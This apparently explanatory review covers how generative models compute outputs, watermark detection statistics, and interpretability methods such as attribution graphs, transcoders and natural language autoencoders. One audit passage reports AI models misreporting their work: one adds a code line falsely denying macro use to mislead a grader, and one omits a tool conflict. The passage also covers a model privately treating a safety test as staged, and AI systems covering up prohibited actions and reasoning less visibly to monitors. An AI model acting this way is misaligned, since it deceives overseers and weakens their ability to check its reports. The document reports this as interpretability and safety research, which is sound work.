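# Transparency of generative models: internal processes, outputs and provenance

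## How generative models produce outputs, and what can be asked about them

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video after training on a large collection of existing examples. ChatGPT and Gemini write text, while FLUX and Stable Diffusion make pictures. Synthetic media is a common name for their output, and it also covers photographs and recordings that a model has substantially altered. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards institute, uses a similar definition.

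People ask for "transparency" about the outputs of generative models in two senses. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review of 63 articles, uses the word for how openly a system operates, including its architecture, its training data and the process that yields an output. NIST's term "digital content transparency" concerns the origins and history of a file. Someone can know a lot about how a system works and nothing about where a particular file came from, or the reverse.

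### From a prompt to a paragraph

A language model works on chunks of text called tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or sometimes a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, puts the size of a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model starts generating from a prompt, which consists of the user's request and any instructions the provider has put before it. It looks up a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt, adds information about the token's position, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Current models have between 12 and somewhat more than 100 layers.

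Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions. For every position the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying the position's current numbers by three learned matrices. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to i, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

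a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_r≤i exp(q_i · k_r / √d)

information added at i = Σ_j≤i a_ij v_j

Here d is the length of a key. In "I deposited money at the bank", attention adds information from "deposited" and "money" to the numbers at "bank". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the numbers at each position separately. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the existing numbers, so information from early layers remains available to later ones.

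The entries of the learned matrices are the model's weights. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the passage through the layers, training and text generation as three separate loops, of which only training changes the weights. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute while processing one input, and they differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the weights as storing a general procedure and the activations as storing what the model has extracted from the current prompt.

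After the last layer the model computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, is a setting that the user or provider chooses. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives an example in which three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.659 ("cat"), 0.242 ("ball") and 0.099 ("car") at T = 1. With the same scores, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.50 at T = 2. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token. Other common settings limit the draw to the few most probable candidates. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, two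 older model families, Farid found that text was coherent only in a narrow range of temperatures, and was repetitive below that range and incoherent above it.

A paragraph of 256 tokens, a little under 200 English words, takes 256 such draws, and a different draw near the start can change everything after it. The draws come from a random-number generator whose starting value is called the random seed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) points out that the computation through the layers is deterministic, but the output can vary unless the program decodes greedily or fixes the seed. The network's computation can therefore explain why "car" received a probability of 0.099, but not why a particular run selected "car", which depended on the seed.

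### From noise to a picture

A widely used kind of image model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over several passes. FLUX.1, which the company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is a convenient example because anyone can download a version of it. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the procedure from the published code.

Two text encoders first convert the prompt into lists of numbers. The program then uses the seed to fill a grid with random numbers. This grid is a compressed stand-in for the picture. It has one-eighth of the picture's width and height, with 16 numbers at each point, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64. A large network of attention and MLP layers takes in the grid, the encoded prompt and a number that gives the current noise level, and predicts how the grid should change. The program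 applies the change and calls the network again with the same weights. Each pass is a denoising step. At the end, a decoder turns the grid into pixels.

The mathematics is short. During training, the developers mix a clean grid z₀ with noise ε in a proportion σ between 0 and 1:

z = (1 − σ) z₀ + σ ε

The network learns to predict v = ε − z₀, the direction from the clean grid to the noise. Generation starts at σ = 1, where z is pure noise, and moves in the opposite direction. A step from σ to a smaller σ′ replaces z with z − (σ − σ′)v. Setting σ′ = 0 gives z₀ ≈ z − σv, which can be used to estimate the finished picture at any intermediate step. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) uses this estimate to measure an object's colour while the image is still forming. The estimate is typically rough at first. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes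 generation as a gradual refinement of coarse structures into fine details.

The number of steps varies by model. The tests in *FADE* (2026) ran FLUX.1[dev] and the video model HunyuanVideo for 50 steps each, while the faster FLUX.1[schnell] can run in four. Newer models keep the same general design but change the components. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes FLUX.2-klein as using a language model to encode the prompt and a denoising network with 3.9 billion weights. FLUX.1 is deterministic once the initial noise is set, whereas a language model samples at random for every token.

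In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) gave FLUX.1[schnell] the prompt "a white stop sign", and the sign often came out red. They attribute the error to an association between stop signs and red, learned from the training data, that outweighs the word "white".

### Four questions about one output

Suppose this image of a red stop sign appears on a website without a caption. One person might ask how the model computed it, in particular why the sign is red. Another might ask which training pictures shaped it. A third might only want to know which model made it, and a fourth whether a model made it at all, since photographs of red stop signs are common. The same questions apply to the 256-token paragraph if a student hands it in as an essay.

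The answers are largely independent. Confirming that FLUX.1 made the picture does not explain the colour. However, tracing a computation or searching a training set requires first knowing which model to examine. Research on explanation usually assumes the model is known. *Explainable Generative AI*, for example, distinguishes explanations of a particular output, of internal representations, and of the data behind an output, and all three start from a known model. NIST starts from the file instead, and distinguishes methods that record the origin of content from methods that detect whether it is synthetic.

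What an investigator can find out about a generative model depends on what they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify investigators by their access rather than their official role. In their scheme, a white-box investigator has the weights and training data, a grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system, and a black-box investigator has only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean that the provider returns some extra information with the output, such as its probability.

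Two kinds of people don't fit this scheme well. Someone who finds a file online has less than black-box access, because they have a single output without the prompt and can't query the model. Someone who holds the key to a watermark, an imperceptible statistical signal in the content itself, may be able to recognise a model's outputs without having seen its weights. In the table below, an API user is a customer who sends prompts to a provider's model and receives outputs, without access to its internals.

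| Question | Evidence | Someone holding the weights | API user | Key holder | Person with only the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the model compute the output? | Activations, and the effect of changing them during generation | Available on a rerun with the same prompt, seed and settings | Outputs, sometimes token probabilities or written reasoning | None | None |
| Which training data shaped it? | The training examples together with the weights | Only if the training data is available too | Indirect hints from the model's responses | None | At most, a visible copy of a known work |
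| Which model made it? | A mark that identifies the model, provider logs, or resemblance to a model's known outputs | Can compare the item with the model's outputs | Can collect outputs for comparison | Can identify the source if the mark is specific to it | Signed metadata if it survives, otherwise an estimate |
| Did any model make it? | Any mark, or traces in the content | Can test for one model's involvement, not for all models | The same, with less evidence | A positive result if the mark is present; its absence settles little | Metadata, public detectors, or judgement from the content alone |

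Activations are the most short-lived evidence in the ordering that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose, because the hardware may overwrite them within or between requests. An investigator who wants them later has to rerun the generation, and the result may depend on the model version, the inference settings and the seed, among other things. The weights and the training data are the most durable evidence, but they usually stay with the developer. For the person first affected by an output, the evidence that would best explain it is therefore often the hardest to obtain.

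### Why open weights do not amount to an explanation

Many developers publish their models' weights, and people often call these models open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls most of them "open-weight" instead, because their developers withhold the training code and datasets. Barolo names OLMo 2, from the research institute AI2, as one of the few projects that release everything. FLUX.1 is more typical. Greenberg had to work out its architecture from the code because the developers had published no technical documentation, and they have not disclosed the training data. No one can therefore tell from the weights alone which photographs of stop signs contributed to the red one.

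How a model computes an output is hard to determine even with access to its weights. The denoising network of FLUX.1[schnell] has about 12 billion weights (*NanoFLUX*, 2026), and none is labelled with its function. Researchers with access to the weights can rerun a prompt, record the activations, alter some of them and see how the picture changes. Mazur and colleagues trained additional networks to break the activations into recognisable features, then used these to build attribution graphs, diagrams of which earlier features contributed to a later one. Each graph explains only one feature at one layer, one position and one denoising step, which is far from explaining the whole picture.

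A mark has the opposite limitation. A watermark, or a signed record such as Content Credentials that travels with the file as metadata, can show a stranger that a model was involved. But NIST observes that a watermark may encode nothing more than its own presence. The picture would carry the same watermark whether the sign had come out white or red. This is true even of watermarks added during generation, by shifting token probabilities or planting a pattern in the initial noise, because the signal that the detector checks for does not include the steps that made the sign red.

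### Reading a test result

Any test for a mark, or for synthetic origin in general, can flag an item that lacks the property being tested for or miss one that has it. The false positive rate is the share of items without the property that the test flags, and the detection rate is the share of items with the property that it flags. A p-value applies to a single result and is the probability of a result at least as strong if the item does not have the property.

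A watermark can use a secret key to label half the vocabulary "green" afresh at each position. A model with this watermark favours green tokens, while a writer without the key picks them about half the time. If unmarked tokens behave like independent coin tosses, an unmarked 256-token paragraph has 128 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If a paragraph of that length has 152 green tokens, the p-value is about 0.0016, which is the probability of 152 or more without the watermark.

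If the examiner flags every paragraph with at least 152 green tokens, the false positive rate is also 0.16%, or about 16 in 10,000 unmarked paragraphs. The detection rate must be measured on marked paragraphs. If 90 out of 100 reach 152, it is 90%. A threshold of 160 would cut the false positive rate to about 4 in 100,000 but miss more marked text.

A p-value of 0.0016 does not mean that the paragraph has a 0.16% chance of being unmarked. If the examiner checks 10,000 unmarked paragraphs and 100 marked ones with the threshold at 152, the test flags about 16 unmarked paragraphs and 90 marked ones, so roughly 15% of the flagged paragraphs carry no watermark.

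## Tracing how a language model reached an answer

The correct completion of the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is "Austin". A person would usually get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from similar sentences in training, and the output would be identical in both cases.

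*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers worked at Anthropic, so they had access to the model's weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. A researcher picks a prompt and a target token, here "Austin", and traces the target's logit back to the words of the prompt. Each trace explains a single token, so fully explaining a 256-token paragraph would take 256 traces.

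### Superposition

Each MLP contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers at the current position. The MLP multiplies each activation by a fixed list of numbers specific to that neuron and adds the results to the numbers at that position. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several inputs that seem unrelated, which makes it hard to follow a computation neuron by neuron.

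The usual explanation is superposition. A model that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across neurons. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three concepts, P, Q and R. Their directions can be 120 degrees apart:

P = (1, 0), Q = (−1/2, √3/2), R = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To check for P, a later layer multiplies the two activations by P's coordinates and adds the products. The result is 1 if only P is present and −1/2 if only Q or only R is, so a threshold at zero gives the right answer. If all three are present, the activations cancel and the information is lost, so the arrangement suits concepts that rarely occur together. The first neuron has a nonzero activation for each of the three concepts on its own, so someone who looked only at that neuron would find no single meaning.

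However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own can still have polysemantic neurons, for instance if the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. This distinction matters for a dispute that began in late 2026.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

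A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the directions. Researchers train it to rewrite a list of activations x as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on active features. Many of the resulting features respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a tone of voice, although the training objective does not require this.

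A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how an MLP turns its input features into its output features. The MLP's neurons apply a nonlinear function, so the effect of one input feature depends on all the others, and there is no simple way to determine how much each one contributed.

A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP itself. It takes in what the MLP takes in, and predicts what the MLP puts out, using a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

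a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_k≤ℓ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

Here x^ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the feature activations, and ŷ^ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Each active feature adds to this estimate in a fixed direction, in proportion to its activation, so a researcher can follow its contribution past the MLP without going through the neurons. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

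### Building the attribution graph

The transcoder then replaces the model's MLPs. For the prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention proportions and the scaling factors that keep activations in range at the values the original model computed. Wherever the transcoder's estimate differs from the MLP's true output, they add an "error node" equal to the difference. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt.

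With all this fixed, the input to a feature t is a plain sum over earlier features, prompt tokens and error nodes:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_(s→t)

Each term in the sum is the weight of one arrow in the attribution graph. For example, with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature might receive 2.4 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from a "state" feature and −0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.6, nearly all of it from "Dallas". If 2.6 is above the feature's threshold, the feature becomes active and contributes to later features.

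Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The program takes the absolute value of each arrow and scales the arrows into every node so that they add up to one. In the example, "Dallas" accounts for 2.4 out of 3.2, or 75%, of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" accounts for 40% of the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. Adding up the strengths of all paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

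B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is the table of scaled arrows and I is the identity matrix. The program keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the target. Ameisen and colleagues typically removed nine nodes in ten this way, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, and the features have no names. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages of text in which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. They then group features with similar roles on the prompt into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough for all their cases.

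### The Dallas graph and its tests

In the finished graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" group contributes to "Texas", which contributes to "say Austin", a group that promotes "Austin". A parallel path runs from "capital" to "say a capital" and then to "say Austin". This suggests that Haiku takes both steps. Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside them, so both explanations of the answer can be true.

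The graph describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently. To check, the researchers set the features in one group of the original model to a negative multiple of their normal activations during generation, and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output. They had fixed their labels and groups beforehand. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

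For a more demanding test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited "Texas" and activated "California". The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not produce this result, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swaps to places that are not US states also worked, but some needed much stronger activation.

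The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Because this agreement is not evidence for the graph, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### How much the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt, and they selected their published examples from that quarter. They write that even in the successful cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

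One reason is that the transcoder only approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, without error nodes, it predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time in an 18-layer test model. The sample left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. The figure was probably no higher for Haiku, where the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, against about 11.5% in the test model. Error nodes correct the output on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them, and a path traced back to one ends there.

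The replacement model may also reach the right output through different steps from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers. A cross-layer transcoder can also oversimplify. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to a single early step.

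Because the method also freezes the attention proportions, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

All this takes a lot of human labour, even for a ten-word prompt. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate reading the graphs. Their program compares features by which prompt tokens activate them and which output tokens they promote, and groups the similar ones. A language model then writes several descriptions of each group, another model predicts the group's behaviour from each description alone, and the program keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, automatic descriptions of what activates a group did about as well as human ones (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and automatic descriptions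 of a group's effect on the output did better than human ones (0.81 against 0.65). The researchers still had to choose the number of groups by hand.

### Explanations in ordinary language

In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that describes an activation in sentences instead of using a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents this tool, a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation (here the whole list of numbers at one position in one layer) in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original numbers from these paragraphs alone.

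If h is the activation and z the text, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a better estimate. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

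Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so both copies were first trained on summaries. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarised many text fragments, and the verbalizer learned to write each fragment's summary from the activation at the fragment's last token. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. It also gave the explanations a readable style that persisted through later training.

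Anthropic used the tool to audit new models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the response. This led the researchers to search for training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not, and they found some. In another test, the user asked for a sum whose answer was 491, and a rigged tool returned 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had computed 491 in advance, and an attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the rigged tool ran.

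Some explanations described things that the models had left out of their written text. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro in a task despite instructions not to, and added a line of code declaring that it had used none. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. In a safety test, Opus 4.6 declined an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test, but one explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check directly whether a model represents its situation as a test, but such explanations were more common in tests than in normal use, and became less common after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

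An explanation can allow good reconstruction and still be false, because the training objective doesn't require the text to be accurate or even to mean anything to a human reader. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

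A more common problem is confabulation. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. A false detail like this can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training while reconstruction improved. The researchers advise relying on broad themes and on statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They based this advice on statements about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the advice holds equally well for statements about the model's reasoning.

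Interventions can partly check an explanation. For a couplet that Opus 4.6 was going to end with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit words in an explanation to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in a mouse-related rhyme. This supports the explanation's main theme, but not every sentence in it. The autoencoder also describes only one point in the computation. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a similar tool that would explain what happens between two layers, but the work is at an early stage.

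### Neurons or learned features

In 2026 several groups disputed the assumption behind sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which is that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be studied directly.

The case for learned features had rested partly on direct comparisons with the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, and found the transcoders much easier to interpret and much better at reproducing the model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that this comparison used a weak version of the neuron approach, because it selected neurons by how active they were rather than by how much they affected the output.

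They selected neurons by estimated effect instead, and tested them on grammar. After "The parents", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is". They kept a small set of neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, then calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb when it runs with only the selected neurons (C), with all of them (M) or with none (∅). In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons brought this close to 1, which was as good as a set of sparse-autoencoder features of similar size. They also traced the Dallas question in the same model. The program found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 that fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku. Changing five of the groups altered the answer in the expected way, while the "state" group had no such effect. The two-step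 explanation of "Austin" thus does not depend on the choice of unit, at least for this question. Arora and colleagues concede that 257 neurons are still too many for a person to interpret easily.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues against superposition more broadly. It re-examines the image model that had supplied the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. After changes to the architecture, but not to the size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that ordinary design faults had caused the mixed responses. On this view, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have extended their range in small steps. One neuron for the letters "iy" came to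 respond to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how one distinguishes one job from two and on how many weak activations one counts.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on a newer Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but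 the comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart two passages on related subjects. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Also in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They read what a neuron writes with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the concepts represented at a given layer by averaging, over many positions, how small changes there affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey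 (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average, so the 1% figure depends on an imperfect method.

Shone and Dunlap also found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons were generally related to the fact, but a reader would need to consider all of them together. The main difficulty with the neuron approach is the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's own model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%, once the count includes an expert that is active on every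 token.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection. Researchers took up this work largely to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may not be so easy to describe there.

Learned features take a lot of compute to train, and they leave an error that nobody can interpret. One concept may also split across several features, or a specific feature may take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should learn as much as they can from neurons before turning to learned features, since neurons need no extra training and are part of the actual model.

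Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits it and whether it plays one causal role. A unit can pass one test and fail another, as the "John" neuron does. The recent evidence makes it hard to maintain that neurons are mostly meaningless. But a person could not read an explanation made up of a quarter of a million meaningful neurons per token, so some form of grouping or selection seems necessary with either unit.

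### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal that led to the Dallas graph. For years its main aim was to understand models completely, by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research into model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

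Partial tools can already be useful for such work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons that detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

Lindsey's reasons concern the abilities of the newest models. Developers watch for misbehaviour mainly by reading a model's outputs and its written reasoning, which works less well if the model does more of its reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants methods that inspect activations directly, during training and in use.

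Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions their instructions prohibited. Investigators want to know what in the context or training led a model to act as it did. As with the Russian replies, they may be able to find the cause and confirm it in the training data without first understanding the rest of the model.

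## Tracing how an image model composed a picture

An image model processes the whole picture at every denoising step, so it has no single output to trace like a language model's token "Austin". Researchers have therefore asked narrower questions, such as which word of the prompt corresponds to which part of the picture, or why a particular internal feature is active in a particular place.

### Linking words to regions

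Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, linked words to regions in Stable Diffusion 2.0. This model takes in the prompt through cross-attention, a form of attention in which the queries come from locations in the picture and the keys come from the words of the prompt. The attention proportions record how strongly each location draws on each word. There are many sets of them, because each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. DAAM enlarges them all to the size of the picture and adds them up:

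D_k(x, y) = Σ F_k(x, y)

Here F_k(x, y) is the proportion that one head gives to word k at the point (x, y), and the sum runs over all heads, layers and denoising steps. The result is a heat map for each word.

To test the maps, Tang and colleagues outlined the objects in 200 generated pictures by hand. For each map, they kept the region where values reached at least 40% of the maximum, then divided the area it shared with the object's outline by the total area the two covered together. This overlap averaged between 58% and 65%, compared with about 20% for a map that covered the whole picture.

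The maps also helped explain some common errors. The prompt "a giraffe and a zebra" tended to produce only one of the animals. Across 1,000 prompts that each named two objects, both objects appeared in 52% of pictures if they were of a similar kind and in 61% if they were not. When the two objects' heat maps overlapped heavily, both appeared in 36% or fewer of the pictures. Adjectives often affected more of the picture than the object they described. When the prompt asked for a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture, and the shed did not look clean.

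However, a heat map leaves out most of the computation. It shows how much a location draws on a word, but not what information the word supplies or how later layers use it. The map for "white" could cover the whole stop sign even if the sign came out red. Another word in the prompt can also shift attention to the wrong object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that, in scenes with a carrot and an eggplant, the prompt "a purple carrot" moved the attention for "carrot" to the eggplant.

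DAAM weights all attention heads equally. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) obtains better maps by choosing the heads most relevant to a concept. DAAM is still used as a baseline, for example in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026), which treats such maps as useful evidence but not as true outlines of objects.

The first 19 layers of FLUX.1 keep separate streams of numbers for the picture and the text. For a 512-by-512-pixel picture, the image stream has 1,024 positions, one for each small patch, and the text stream has 512. In each layer, joint attention lets every position draw on both streams, and then each stream passes through its own MLP. The remaining 38 layers process the two streams together.

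The raw attention proportions in FLUX only give maps for words in the prompt, and adding a word to the prompt changes the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) adds words that take in information from the image stream but pass none back, so the picture stays the same. It makes its maps by comparing the output of attention at each image patch with the output for each added word, rather than from the attention proportions. On a standard set of 4,276 labelled images, these maps located objects more accurately than those of 11 other methods, including DAAM. This is good evidence that FLUX represents where things are, but it doesn't explain why an object looks the way it does.

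### Sparse autoencoders on FLUX

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) looked for individual concepts in the image stream. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, they trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1[schnell], mostly at the last two-stream layer. In their first attempts, more than 99% of the features were "dead", meaning they almost never became active. The activations in FLUX vary mostly along a few dozen directions, and the surviving features were concentrated in those. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

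The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash then described what the strongest examples of each feature had in common and judged whether further images fitted the description. Features generally scored higher than the image model's MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored very well.

Adding a feature to the activations often changed the picture as the feature's label suggested, but only if the prompt was already related to that feature. For example, a feature for anime style affected the prompt "A cartoon" but not "A person". Shabalin and colleagues trained on 256-by-256-pixel pictures generated in a single step, so their features describe how FLUX responds to pure noise, not how a picture develops.

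Other work confirms that an easily labelled feature can still be a poor control. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two other image models and found that some reconstructed the activations accurately while using only a small part of their features. They then tried 1,000 edits, such as making a dress red, using one feature for each. The best version achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a direction computed with the activations of the desired picture, which a user would not normally have. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best strength for each edit afterwards. In one example, doubling the strength did not make the dress redder but nearly doubled the changes to the rest of the picture.

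### Tracing a feature back through both streams

Like those trained on language models, these autoencoders do not show how one feature produces another through an MLP. Mazur and colleagues therefore trained transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a few active features, on FLUX.1[schnell]. They trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for each of the two streams in each of the first 16 layers.

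In a language model the same transcoder can serve for every token. In FLUX, the typical activations change from one denoising step to the next, so each transcoder also receives the current step t and adjusts its input x accordingly:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

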